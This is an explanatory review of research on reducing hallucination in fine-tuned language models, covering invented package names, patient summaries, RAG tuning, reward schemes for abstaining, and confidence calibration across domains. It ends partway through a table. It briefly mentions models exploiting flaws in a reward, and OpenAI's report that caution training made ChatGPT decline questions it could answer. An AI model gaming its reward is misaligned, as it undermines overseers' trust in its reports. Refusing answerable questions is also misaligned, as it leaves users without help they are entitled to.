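Tuning DeepSeek-Coder removed almost all the invented package names on the training prompts and about half on unseen prompts of the same type. It removed only about 15% from installation commands and none from programs. All four tests concern Python packages, so a company would probably call them all "in-domain".

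Even with the halved rate on unseen prompts, 48% of DeepSeek-Coder's answers to them still contained at least one invented package, down from 83% before tuning. On the training prompts, the share fell from 81% to 6%, so a company that tested only on those would greatly underestimate how often the tuned model invents packages on unseen prompts.

The zeros in the table come from tuned models that had practically stopped naming packages, so they don't count as successes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues define the rate as zero when there are no names to count. Before tuning, 66% of Llama 3.1's answers to the installation prompts named at least one real package, and after tuning none did. Qwen3 also practically stopped naming packages on installation commands, as did Llama 3.1 on programs. Tests made up entirely of invented entities have a similar problem, because a model can pass them by rejecting everything.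 Both kinds of test need to check that the model can still give good answers.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues designed their own method, BOUND, to avoid this. It adds LoRA matrices to just five parts of the network, chosen because they most affect the model's preference for invented over real names. The loss has three terms. One rewards the real names, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The second penalises each invented name *h* by

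−log(1 − p(h))

where p(h) is the probability the model gives to that name, adjusted for its length. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.1 it is only about 0.1, so training pushes hardest against the names the model is most likely to produce. The third term penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities on related prompts.

Averaged over the three models, BOUND cut the share of invented package names by 80% on the training prompts and by 65% on unseen ones, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it by 38% on unseen prompts. The models also kept naming real packages. The reduction was smaller on tasks less like the training prompts, at 34% for installation commands and 13% for programs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a transferable distinction between real and invented packages. The result for programs suggests that it transfers rather weakly,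 perhaps because, as they point out, a program names the modules it imports and not the packages themselves.

Each term of the loss mattered. Without the reward for real names, only 15% of answers contained a real package, compared with 82% for the full method. Without the penalty on invented names, 56% of the names were invented, more than the untuned models' average of about 44% on unseen prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the results for ordinary fine-tuning, which also rewards only real names but lowered the rate of invented names on the same task. The two methods change different parts of the network, so the penalty may matter more for one than the other.

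### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues report an even larger reduction with a method they call Adaptive Unlearning. "Unlearning" here means training a model to stop producing certain outputs. The method works in a loop:

1. The model answers a programming prompt, and a program looks up every package it names in a copy of the PyPI list.
2. Training raises the probability of the real names and lowers that of the invented ones. A separate loss term holds the rest of the text close to the model's earlier behavior.
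3. Once a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewrites it in different words and the loop continues with the new version.

On DeepSeek-Coder 7B, this cut the share of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6%. On a 16-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%. Unlike with the earlier fine-tuning, the smaller model's average score on four coding benchmarks rose, from 67.0% to 68.6%. The larger model's score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%.

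One prompt asked for a Python framework supporting two web standards, WSGI and ASGI. At first the model favored packages called "wsgi" and "asgi", names it had apparently made up from the words of the question. During training, the probability of these invented names fell towards zero, and two real names, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from near zero to near certainty.

The 88% figure comes from a test with only 20 training prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and 40 test prompts that reworded those 20, two for each. The test therefore measured how well the model handled new wording and barely measured how well it handled new programming tasks. Even on these reworded prompts, the share of invented names stayed at 10.7% (12.7% in another passage of the paper) without the rewriting step, compared with 3.9% with six rewrites per prompt and 6.3% with ten.

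Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues describe the change to the model as "surgical", and checked this by measuring how far its output probabilities moved from those of the base model. For the 7B model, the shift was 1.42 on questions about packages, 0.08 on code and 0.99 on general instructions. The change doesn't seem very surgical, since the shift on general instructions was about 70% of the shift on packages. A simpler method that only lowered the probability of invented names reduced their share to 7.2%. It shifted the model by just 0.07 on general instructions and left its coding scores unchanged. The simpler method might be the better choice for many users, since nobody knows how the larger shift affected the model's answers on other subjects.

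PackMonitor, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, also uses the list but requires no training. When the model writes a package name in an installation command, PackMonitor works out at each token which continuations could still lead to a name on the PyPI list and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This prevents the model from completing a plausible name that isn't on the list, such as "google-protobuf".

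The share of invented names fell to 0% for all five models tested, because PackMonitor allows only names on its list. HumanEval scores did not change, and answers took at most 28% longer. The guarantee covers only installation commands in a chat, and it depends on the quality of the list. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, PackMonitor will let it through. Such a list would do more harm in Adaptive Unlearning, which would train the model to recommend the attacker's package, as Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues acknowledge.

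### When the facts are in the prompt

In the studies discussed so far, the model had to draw the right answer from its parameters. When a model summarizes a text, the facts are in its input and it only has to stick to them, but fine-tuning can still teach it to depart from them.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarize a hospital's notes for the patient. Doctors' own summaries are the obvious training data, but they often include details, usually true, that the doctor knew from elsewhere and that aren't in the notes. Training on these summaries rewards a model for adding facts with no source in its input, and for a new patient it has to make such facts up.

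Two sixth-year medical students marked every detail in 100 doctors' summaries that the notes didn't support. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the original summaries and another on versions with the unsupported details removed or replaced. On 20 new cases, the first copy averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary and the second 1.55. The students counted anything the notes didn't support, true or not, apart from general medical knowledge and advice. The second copy's summaries contained more medical jargon, but they were about as long as the first's and missed about as many key facts, so the drop in hallucinations didn't come from leaving more out.

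With only 20 cases and a lot of variation between them, the difference of 1.05 has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.4 if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent. Both models summarised the same cases, which probably narrows the margin, but the evidence is still only suggestive. The comparison is also between two training sets, with no score for Llama 2 before tuning. GPT-4 produced 0.45 hallucinations per summary with no examples, so even in 2024 tuning a weaker model on cleaner data was not the best way to get accurate summaries. For the company, the lesson is not to train on its support staff's old replies as they stand if they mention things staff learned from a customer on the phone.

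Many companies would use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of relying on the model's memory. A RAG system searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering* (Rakin, Shibly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning such a system on one domain, hotel customer service, reduces hallucination. The collection had about 50,000 passages, and the system was trained on about 15,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 had written from them. The text generator was BART, a small model from before the era of chatbots.

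The hallucination test had 100 questions. Ninety were about passages with false or misleading information inserted, and ten had no basis in any passage. Human annotators marked the answers without knowing which system had written them.

| Answers out of 100 | Not tuned on hotels | Generator and question encoder tuned | Search component adapted | Search and generator tuned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
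| Hallucinated | 29 | 23 | 20 | 15 |
| – conflict with known facts | 24 | 15 | 14 | 6 |
| – conflict with the input | 5 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Fully correct | 40 | 26 | 22 | 18 |

Tuning all the parts together cut hallucinations by about half and conflicts with known facts by three quarters. Conflicts with the text supplied to the model rose from 5 to 9 answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. If the rise is real, one possible explanation is that the tuned generator had learned what hotel answers usually look like and relied on that when the supplied text was unusual.

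The last row is more worrying because fully correct answers fell from 40 to 18, while ambiguous and incomplete ones became much more common. Many of the answers that no longer counted as hallucinations were apparently just vague. But on a separate set of ordinary hotel questions, tuning raised exact matches from 4% to 17%, so the system had not simply got worse. Its behavior on passages with planted errors may not predict its behavior on normal ones very well.

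Rakin and colleagues also report hallucinated answers to all ten questions that had no basis in the passages. They seem to mean that this was true of every system. If so, hallucinated answers to the 90 questions about hotel passages fell from 19 to 5 with full tuning, while those to the other ten questions stayed at ten. Ten questions are very few, and the rate on them could not have risen any further. Still, an average over all 100 questions hides the fact that the large improvement was confined to questions about the passages.

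### What the successes have in common

The answers in all of these cases had a narrow format. A package recommendation is a short list of names, and hotel questions come in a limited number of types. Kaplan and colleagues found that models learn the format of the training answers before they learn new facts from them, so a small dataset may be enough to remove errors that come from answering in the wrong way. The narrow format probably also explains some of the damage. After training on 50 lists of packages, Llama 3.1 named no packages when it had to write installation commands.

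Repetition also helps models in the package studies. A few popular packages are the right answer to many questions, and models tend to repeat the names they invent. In the HFuzzer test, DeepSeek-Coder gave invented names 155 times but used only 74 different ones, so training it to avoid one name could prevent several errors. CodeLlama's 63 invented names were all different, and it improved less than DeepSeek-Coder in the original fine-tuning experiment. That fits this explanation, although two models are too few to establish it. The Lamini functions were harder because each name had its own meaning, so learning one helped little with the next.

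Another difference is that the package models mostly didn't have to learn anything new. Liu, Zhao and colleagues built their training answers from real names that the model had already produced. They argue that the models have learned many real package names but don't reliably separate them from plausible inventions. The Lamini functions were probably new to Llama 2, and training a model on facts it has already learned generally helps more than training it on new ones.

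Finally, a closed list of all valid names lets a developer clean the training data automatically, identify exactly which tokens to discourage, and measure the result without a human or a second model as judge. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues limit their method to fields with such a list, including bibliographic databases and formal mathematics, and exclude open-ended factual claims. The medical students had no such list and needed 70 hours each to label 200 summaries.

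The accounting company's program has a fixed set of menus and commands, so the company could check every menu name in the model's answers and train the model against using names that don't exist, or block them as PackMonitor does. That would stop the model from sending customers to a menu that doesn't exist, but not from sending them to the wrong menu. It also wouldn't help the model explain why an invoice total is off by a cent.

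## What a fine-tuned model answers when it lacks the fact

If the manual doesn't say when the program locks an idle session, the company's tuned model may still reply "After 15 minutes". Checking the reply against a list of valid menu names would not catch this error. A popular explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to answer such questions whether or not it has the answer.

### The imitation argument

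The people who write training answers know things that the model doesn't. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, worked out the consequences for behavior cloning, which trains a model to copy the actions of human experts. SFT is a form of behavior cloning in which those actions are written answers.

Gao's example is a person with more common sense than the model, who rarely needs to ask questions about everyday matters. A model that copies this person will ask just as rarely, although it knows less and ought to ask more. It then has to act without information that the person had. Gao uses a standard identity from probability theory to show that this amounts to guessing:

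P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the expert writes, h is the information the expert had and the model lacks, and P(h) is the probability the model gives to each possible h. Sampling an answer from the left-hand side is equivalent to drawing an h from P(h) and then answering as if that h were known. In the idle session example, the expert would have looked up the number. The model in effect draws one, perhaps 15 because many programs use it, and states it as confidently as the expert would.

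Gao thought the worst thing about this failure was that the model gives no sign of it. The company could put everything it thinks the model needs into the prompt, but the model wouldn't show that something was missing. Gao also expected the problem to persist in far more capable models, because copying doesn't reward a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge. If the expert knows less than the model, the model instead learns to ignore what it knows. That is usually less dangerous, but it makes the model look less capable than it is.

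When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it gave a similar reason for some of the chatbot's false answers: the ideal answer depends on what information the model has, not on what the human demonstrator knows. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, applied this argument to individual facts in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. If a model learned in pre-training that Star Wars is science fiction, training it on that answer teaches it to answer when it has the fact. But if it never learned the name of the film about Han Solo, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer when it lacks the fact.

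Schulman also thought that models had the information they needed to do better. On the podcast Talk RL, he pointed out that models are generally well calibrated on single tokens, meaning that a token they give a probability of 80% is right about 80% of the time. He therefore didn't think that getting a model to express uncertainty about as well as a person does was an insurmountable problem, though he expected trouble with questions at the edge of its knowledge.

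This and Gao's view that copying doesn't encourage calibration can both be right, despite the apparent conflict. The training loss rewards accurate probabilities for the next word an expert would write. A model could give "15" a probability of 30% and be perfectly calibrated in that sense. It still answers "After 15 minutes", because the experts in its training data never wrote that there was a 30% chance of it being 15.

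Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credits Schulman with the argument and makes it more precise by limiting it to questions that a model has to answer from memory, which leaves out summaries of a supplied text and creative writing. He argues that if the model lacks the answer to a training question, it may either memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or learn to make things up in general.

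Goldberg concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates its own answers and a scorer rates them. Invented answers will usually be wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on facts it contains or to abstain. He also warns against training an open model on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models, a common practice at the time. The two models contain different facts, so the open model would learn to make up an answer when only GPT has the fact, and perhaps to abstain when only the open model has it.

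Goldberg writes that the argument "provably holds", but he doesn't give a proof, and some readers were unconvinced. One commenter pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an earlier model, in which SFT versions hallucinated less than both the base model and the versions with further RL. Another replied that SFT versions hallucinated less than RL versions only at the largest model size. An overall hallucination rate doesn't settle the dispute, because the argument concerns only questions whose answers the model lacks.

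Other commenters objected that fine-tuning can also change what a model knows, so training on "Solo" might simply teach it the film's name. This is Goldberg's first possibility, and it does happen. To measure how much models learn to make things up, researchers have to identify the training questions the base model couldn't answer and change only those answers.

### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues did this with Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter version from 2023 and LoRA. Their hypothesis starts from a difference between training examples. If a question is familiar, the base model already has useful associations between question and answer, and training can build on them. If it is unfamiliar, those associations are mostly missing, so the question gives the model little help in predicting the answer. The model can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions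 tend to be. Kang and colleagues call the best answer of this sort an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over all (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples. Each example has a question xᵢ and a training signal sᵢ, which is the target answer in SFT and a reward function in RL. P(y) assigns a probability to every possible answer y, and L is the loss. "Argmin" means that P_unf is the P(y) with the smallest total loss. The question xᵢ doesn't appear in L, so the guess P_unf is the same for every unfamiliar question.

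In SFT, the best blind guess matches how often each answer occurs. Suppose the company's training set has ten questions that the base model has no basis for answering, and the target is "File" for six of them and "Tools" for four. A fixed guess of 60% "File" and 40% "Tools" gives an average loss of 0.67. An even split gives 0.69, and 90% "File" gives 0.98. Training therefore pushes the model towards 60/40. Under the hypothesis, the tuned model will also fall back on this guess when it is given a new unfamiliar question.

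This goes further than the imitation argument because it predicts which wrong answers a model will give. Kang and colleagues tested it on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where the model outputs only a probability for each of four letters. They trained two copies of Llama 2, each on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions. One copy's target answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The other's had the same even spread on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C.

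On familiar test questions, both copies favored the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter, and the second copy's moved towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. The copies differed only in the answers to their unfamiliar training questions, so this is strong evidence that those answers determine how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer.

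The cut-off for "unfamiliar" questions was an unfamiliarity score of 0.36, at which the base model gave the correct letter a probability of about 70%. The category therefore included some questions that the model would usually have got right. This probably weakened the contrast between the groups rather than creating it.

The TriviaQA experiment, which uses short written answers, is closer to the company's situation. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. They trained three copies of the model, each on different answers.

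| Training answers | Behavior as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more abstentions |
| "I don't know" to the same number of questions, chosen at random, and correct answers to the rest | No change in how readily it abstained |

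The random labels control for how often "I don't know" appears in the training data. Two of the copies trained on equal numbers of abstentions, but only the one whose abstentions matched the gaps in its knowledge learned when to abstain.

The company would normally train on the correct answer to every question, and most of those answers would be unfamiliar to the model because the manual isn't public. If the company relabelled the unfamiliar ones, the model would reply "I don't know" to the questions it was supposed to learn. The company could instead keep 900 answers from the manual and add 100 questions that the manual doesn't answer, with "I don't know" as the target. But if the base model can't tell the two groups apart, the formula puts all 1,000 questions in D_unf, and the blind guess becomes about 10% "I don't know" and 90% invented answers, which is little better than the random labels.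 The company would have to train until the model had memorised the manual's facts, or include the relevant page with each question.

"Blind" is also too strong a word for what happens on TriviaQA. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday has still learned that the answer should be a date. If the formula were literally true, a tuned model would be as likely to answer a question about a novelist with the name of a river as with a person's name. Kang and colleagues sorted the answers only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", so we can't tell from the experiment how much the wrong answers depended on the question. They acknowledge that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions best and that many real questions are partly familiar.

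Kang and colleagues tested models on the same task they trained them on, so their results cover missing knowledge but not a change of domain. The results don't show whether a model that has learned to abstain on one dataset also abstains on others. The hypothesis also doesn't predict new errors on facts the model already knew. If fine-tuning causes such errors, another mechanism may be responsible, such as interference between new facts and stored ones.

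### Rewards for abstaining

Goldberg's case for RL assumes that the scorer treats a wrong answer as worse than an abstention. Kang and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. On MMLU they added a fifth option, E, for abstaining, and on TriviaQA the model could reply "I don't know". They then compared two reward schemes:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining scores the same as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 |
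| Abstaining scores zero | +2 | −3 | 0 |

A model that guesses at random among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

This is better than −3 but worse than 0. The best blind guess is therefore to pick a letter under the first scheme and to abstain under the other. More generally, if the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

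2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

When a correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3, the score for abstaining determines when a model should guess. If abstaining also loses 3 points, answering is better whenever the model has any chance of being correct. If abstaining scores zero, answering is better only when that chance is above 60%. The trained models behaved roughly this way. Under both schemes, they favored the correct answer on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, models trained on the first scheme increasingly guessed, while those trained on the second increasingly abstained.

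Kang and colleagues got a model to abstain with supervised training alone, by choosing the right target answers, and got another to guess by using RL with the wrong rewards. The argument that supervised training teaches models to make things up and RL corrects this is therefore too simple. Goldberg objected to supervised training on the grounds that developers don't know what a model knows. Sampling 12 answers per question gives a usable estimate of that knowledge, at least for short answers, although it takes extra computing and a list of correct answers.

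As Goldberg anticipated, RL can't reward a model for writing "I don't know" if the model never writes it. He proposed starting with some supervised training on abstentions, and Kang and colleagues did much the same. Before RL, they trained the MMLU model to choose E, the abstention option, half the time and the TriviaQA model to reply "I don't know" 40% of the time. Their results therefore show that rewards can teach a model when to abstain, but not that rewards alone would get it to start.

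Plain accuracy counts abstentions as errors too. Santosh Vempala, presenting the theoretical work of Kalai and colleagues, argued that training after pre-training often has this flaw and so encourages confident guessing. He proposed +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If an error scores −k, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above k / (1 + k). Setting k to 1.5 gives the same 60% threshold as in the experiment, and setting it to 3 raises the threshold to 75%. The company could set k according to how much trouble a wrong answer causes. For a question about tax settings, it might choose 9, which raises the threshold to 90%.

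All of this requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. MMLU and TriviaQA come with answer keys, but OpenAI wrote in 2022 that it had no source of truth during ChatGPT's RL training, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Gao expected RL to encourage calibration, since an overconfident model gets less reward, but he also thought that models would exploit flaws in the reward. The company at least has reference answers for questions the manual answers. Goldberg suggested using a second model to check whether the tuned model's answer means the same as the reference.

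### When the scorer lacks the fact too

Developers often train a reward model to score long answers, but the reward model can also lack facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to output 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. On unfamiliar test examples, the scores moved towards 1 if the unfamiliar training examples all contained correct answers, and towards 0 if they all contained incorrect ones. Scores that are too high are more harmful, because RL would then reward a model for inventing things that the reward model can't check.

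They therefore designed a "conservative" reward model that gives low scores by default. They started from the same Llama 2 model that writes the answers and trained it on Llama 2's own answers, with each fact marked true or false by FActScore. Where Llama 2 lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly have low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts. Those answers contain many true facts that Llama 2 can't recognize, so the reward model learns to give high scores to things it doesn't know.

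The writing tasks were short biographies and summaries of the plots of books and films. The supervised model learned from the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, and the RL models started from that model. Each true fact earned 2 points and each false one cost 3, so including a fact paid off only above 60% confidence. This is the share of facts that FActScore marked as true:

| | Supervised training | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
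|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The conservative version wrote at least as many true facts as the supervised model and far fewer false ones, so it didn't improve merely by writing less. When asked for the premise of "Sam and Friends", an early television puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy called Jimmy. The conservative version described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong about the format but much closer and less specific.

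FActScore supplied the training labels for the reward models and also scored the final results. Some of the gain could come from learning to score well on FActScore, and a check by human readers would have made the result more convincing. Still, both reward models were trained on FActScore labels, so this effect is unlikely to explain all of the difference between them.

### Training on a larger model's answers

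According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has knowledge that they lack. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested a version of this idea with the first LLaMA models, from 2023. They had the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter models each answer TriviaQA questions. If an answer contained one of the accepted answers, that became the training target. If not, the target was "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set of targets and tested it on 17,524 other TriviaQA questions.

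If the idea is right, the 7B model should do worse with the 13B model's targets, because some of those targets are answers that the 7B model lacks. In Kang and colleagues' terms, the 7B model's own targets make the blind guess almost entirely "I don't know", while the 13B model's targets mix in real answers. Wee and Baghdadi tested the tuned models after one to five passes over the data. The averages are as follows:

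| Source of the targets | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 | 8.5% | 15.4% |

Wee and Baghdadi report that wrong answers increased by an average of 125%, with a median increase of 107%. Wrong answers rose at every number of passes tested, by as little as 44% after two passes and as much as 234% after four.

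Right answers also went up, by 11% on average. Overall, the model trained on the 13B model's targets attempted about 1,574 more questions, with 787 more right answers and 787 more wrong ones. Plain accuracy therefore favors the 13B model's targets, but scoring +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining favors the 7B model's own targets, because only half of the extra attempts were right.

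Wee and Baghdadi conclude that the experiment confirms the hypothesis, but the experiment has a serious confound. The 13B model got more questions right, so its targets probably included fewer abstentions, as they point out. A model trained on fewer "I don't know" targets may abstain less often for that reason alone. They could have dropped abstentions from the 7B model's own targets until the shares matched. If wrong answers had then doubled as well, the mismatch in knowledge would not have been the cause. Kang and colleagues' random labels are more informative because they kept the number of abstentions fixed.

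The labels were also rough because Wee and Baghdadi based each one on a single answer, so a fact that the 7B model produced only some of the time could be labeled "I don't know". The 13B model's targets may have restored some of those facts, which would help explain why half of the extra attempts were right. Wee and Baghdadi also don't report a score for the 7B model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether either set of targets made it hallucinate more.

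The targets were TriviaQA's reference answers, not text written by the 13B model. Schulman's prediction was about models that copy whole responses, which can contain many facts and are usually fluent and confident. The experiment may therefore underestimate the problem for a company that has a large model write its training answers. The company could reduce the risk by having the large model take facts only from the manual, then asking the small model each question several times to identify which facts are new to it.

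## Whether confidence and "I don't know" carry over to new domains

Kang and colleagues relabelled training answers so that Llama 2 would abstain on unfamiliar trivia, then tested it on more questions from the same dataset. The accounting company's customers, however, will also ask about topics outside the manual, such as tax law and spreadsheet formulas. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" only to questions about menus may still invent a tax rule.

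Three things could carry over to the new questions, and some carry over much better than others. The model could keep a general habit of abstaining. It could still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Or a cut-off that the company chose using the manual, such as answering only above 80% confidence, could still give the same share of right answers.

### Two measures of confidence

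Suppose the company's model states a confidence with each answer, and the company marks ten of them:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 70% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. It takes the gap between the two in each group b and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

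ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average confidence in b|

Here the gap is 0.3 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.30. Perfect calibration would give zero.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them and the same confidence in 12, so the AUC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

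If the company subtracts 30 points from every stated confidence, the ECE drops to zero and the AUC stays at 0.60. A model that states 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time also has an ECE of zero, but its AUC is 0.5, so its stated confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A change of domain can therefore make stated confidences too high or too low without affecting how well they rank answers.

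### A cut-off borrowed from another dataset

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues studied how well systems decide which questions to answer when the questions come from outside their training domain. In this setup, called selective answering, a system answers only if it is confident enough. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, they found that a model's raw confidence can be unreliable on such questions, and that a separate model that predicts errors does better when it has seen some out-of-domain examples. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True), a score based on the model's own judgement of whether a proposed answer is correct.

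*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares two confidence scores on Qwen3-14B. The baseline, P(True), is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to the words "True" and "False". The other score comes from a learned selector, a LoRA adapter trained on 8,000 of the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions to predict whether each answer was right. The researchers used 500 more TriviaQA questions to rescale both scores, so that a score of 65% should mean the answer has about a 65% chance of being right. They then applied both scores, without further changes, to Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

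| | TriviaQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, P(True) | 0.779 | 0.648 |
| AUC, learned selector | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| Right among answers P(True) put above 65% | 77% | 37% |
| Right among answers the selector put above 65% | 84% | 54% |
| Right among answers the selector put above 85% | 89% | 66% |

The selector's ranking carried over well to NQ, which it was not trained on, and was slightly better there than the P(True) ranking was on TriviaQA. But its cut-offs did not carry over. Answers selected as having at least a 65% chance of being right were right only 54% of the time on NQ. The model was less accurate on NQ (when it answered directly, 26% of its attempts were right, compared with 57% on TriviaQA), so a scale fitted to the easier questions overestimated its accuracy on the harder ones.

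The scoring rule gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, so answering raises the total score only if the share of right answers exceeds the cut-off τ. Across both cut-offs, the selector averaged 0.042 points per question on TriviaQA and −0.012 on NQ, slightly below the zero that a model would score by never answering. Some of that shortfall comes from exact-match marking. After the researchers corrected the marking of the answers they had reviewed by hand, the NQ score was −0.004, with a margin of error that included zero, so the selector may have done about as well on NQ as a model that never answered.

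### Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained the answering model itself to state its confidence as a number. They sampled ten answers to each training question from GPT-4.1-mini, used the most common answer as the target answer, and counted how many samples agreed with it. They set the target confidence to how often answers with that level of agreement were right. For example, if eight out of ten samples agreed and such answers were right 60% of the time, the target was about 60%. They added a little random noise to the confidence targets to keep the model from repeating a handful of round numbers.

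The model generated all the training answers itself, so this procedure taught it no new facts. The model's accuracy rose by only 0.01, which could be chance. Better answers therefore can't explain why its confidence became better ordered.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder multiple-choice version of MMLU), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA. On new questions from the same sets, ECE fell by 0.57 and AUC rose by 0.17. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. These are large improvements, but the untuned model was very poorly calibrated. It stated confidences of around 85% to 95% for nearly everything, and an ECE of 0.75 from overconfidence means that it got at most a quarter of the GSM8K problems right, presumably because it had to answer without writing out its working.

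Three other datasets covered new domains: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), clinical cases (MetaMedQA), and legal reasoning (LegalBench). The last column below is for a model that was also trained on a second task.

| New domain | Measure | Untuned | Trained to state confidence | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | AUC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
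| MetaMedQA | AUC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench | AUC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

AUC rose on all three sets, by 0.05 on average, a bit less than a third of the gain within the training domains. ECE fell by only 0.03 on average. On TruthfulQA, where the untuned model was already fairly well calibrated, training on other subjects raised ECE.

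A further experiment helps explain why the ranking carried over better than the scale. Steyvers and colleagues trained another version directly on the agreement between samples, without converting it into accuracy. Within the training domains, its AUC was about the same as with the conversion, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. The ranking seems to come from how consistently the model answers, a property it has on any subject. The scale depends on how often consistent answers were right on the three training sets, and that relationship may not hold for misconceptions or legal questions.

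In the second task, the model compared two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on stated confidence made the model no better at choosing the question it went on to get right, and slightly worse at choosing the one it answered more consistently. This is surprising, because the model could estimate its confidence on both questions and pick the higher. Training only on comparisons improved comparisons on new domains, but for stated confidence it left ECE unchanged to two decimal places and lowered AUC by 0.02.

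Training on both tasks together gave the best stated confidence on new domains, although ECE on TruthfulQA was still higher than the untuned model's. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar pattern for stated confidence, but its comparisons on new domains were worse after joint training than after training on comparisons alone (0.66 against 0.69 on the AUC-style measure of consistency).

Variety in the training data also mattered. Models that learned comparisons from only one of the three datasets improved little or not at all on the other two, and sometimes got worse. A company with only one manual to train on lacks that variety, so it would probably do better to add general questions to its confidence training.

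### Relabelling and the "meta-skill"

Many developers want the model to abstain rather than report a numerical confidence. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is much like Kang and colleagues' relabelling. Developers ask the base model every training question, change the target to "I don't know" where it was wrong, and fine-tune it on the result. Researchers can then test the tuned model on held-back questions from the same dataset and on other datasets.

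*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is an influential version. Its main method keeps the correct answer for every question and adds "I am sure" after it if the base model had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, the probability of "sure" contributes to a confidence score.

They trained the first LLaMA models and a similar 3-billion-parameter model on half the subject areas of a dataset and held out the rest as the OOD test. They scored the models by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the share that are correct at each possible cut-off. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the same as the model's accuracy. Each cell gives the R-Tuning score first and the ordinary fine-tuning score second.

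| Model | ParaRel, in-domain | ParaRel, OOD | MMLU, in-domain | MMLU, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 93.2 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 68.4 | 25.0 / 24.2 | 24.8 / 26.1 |
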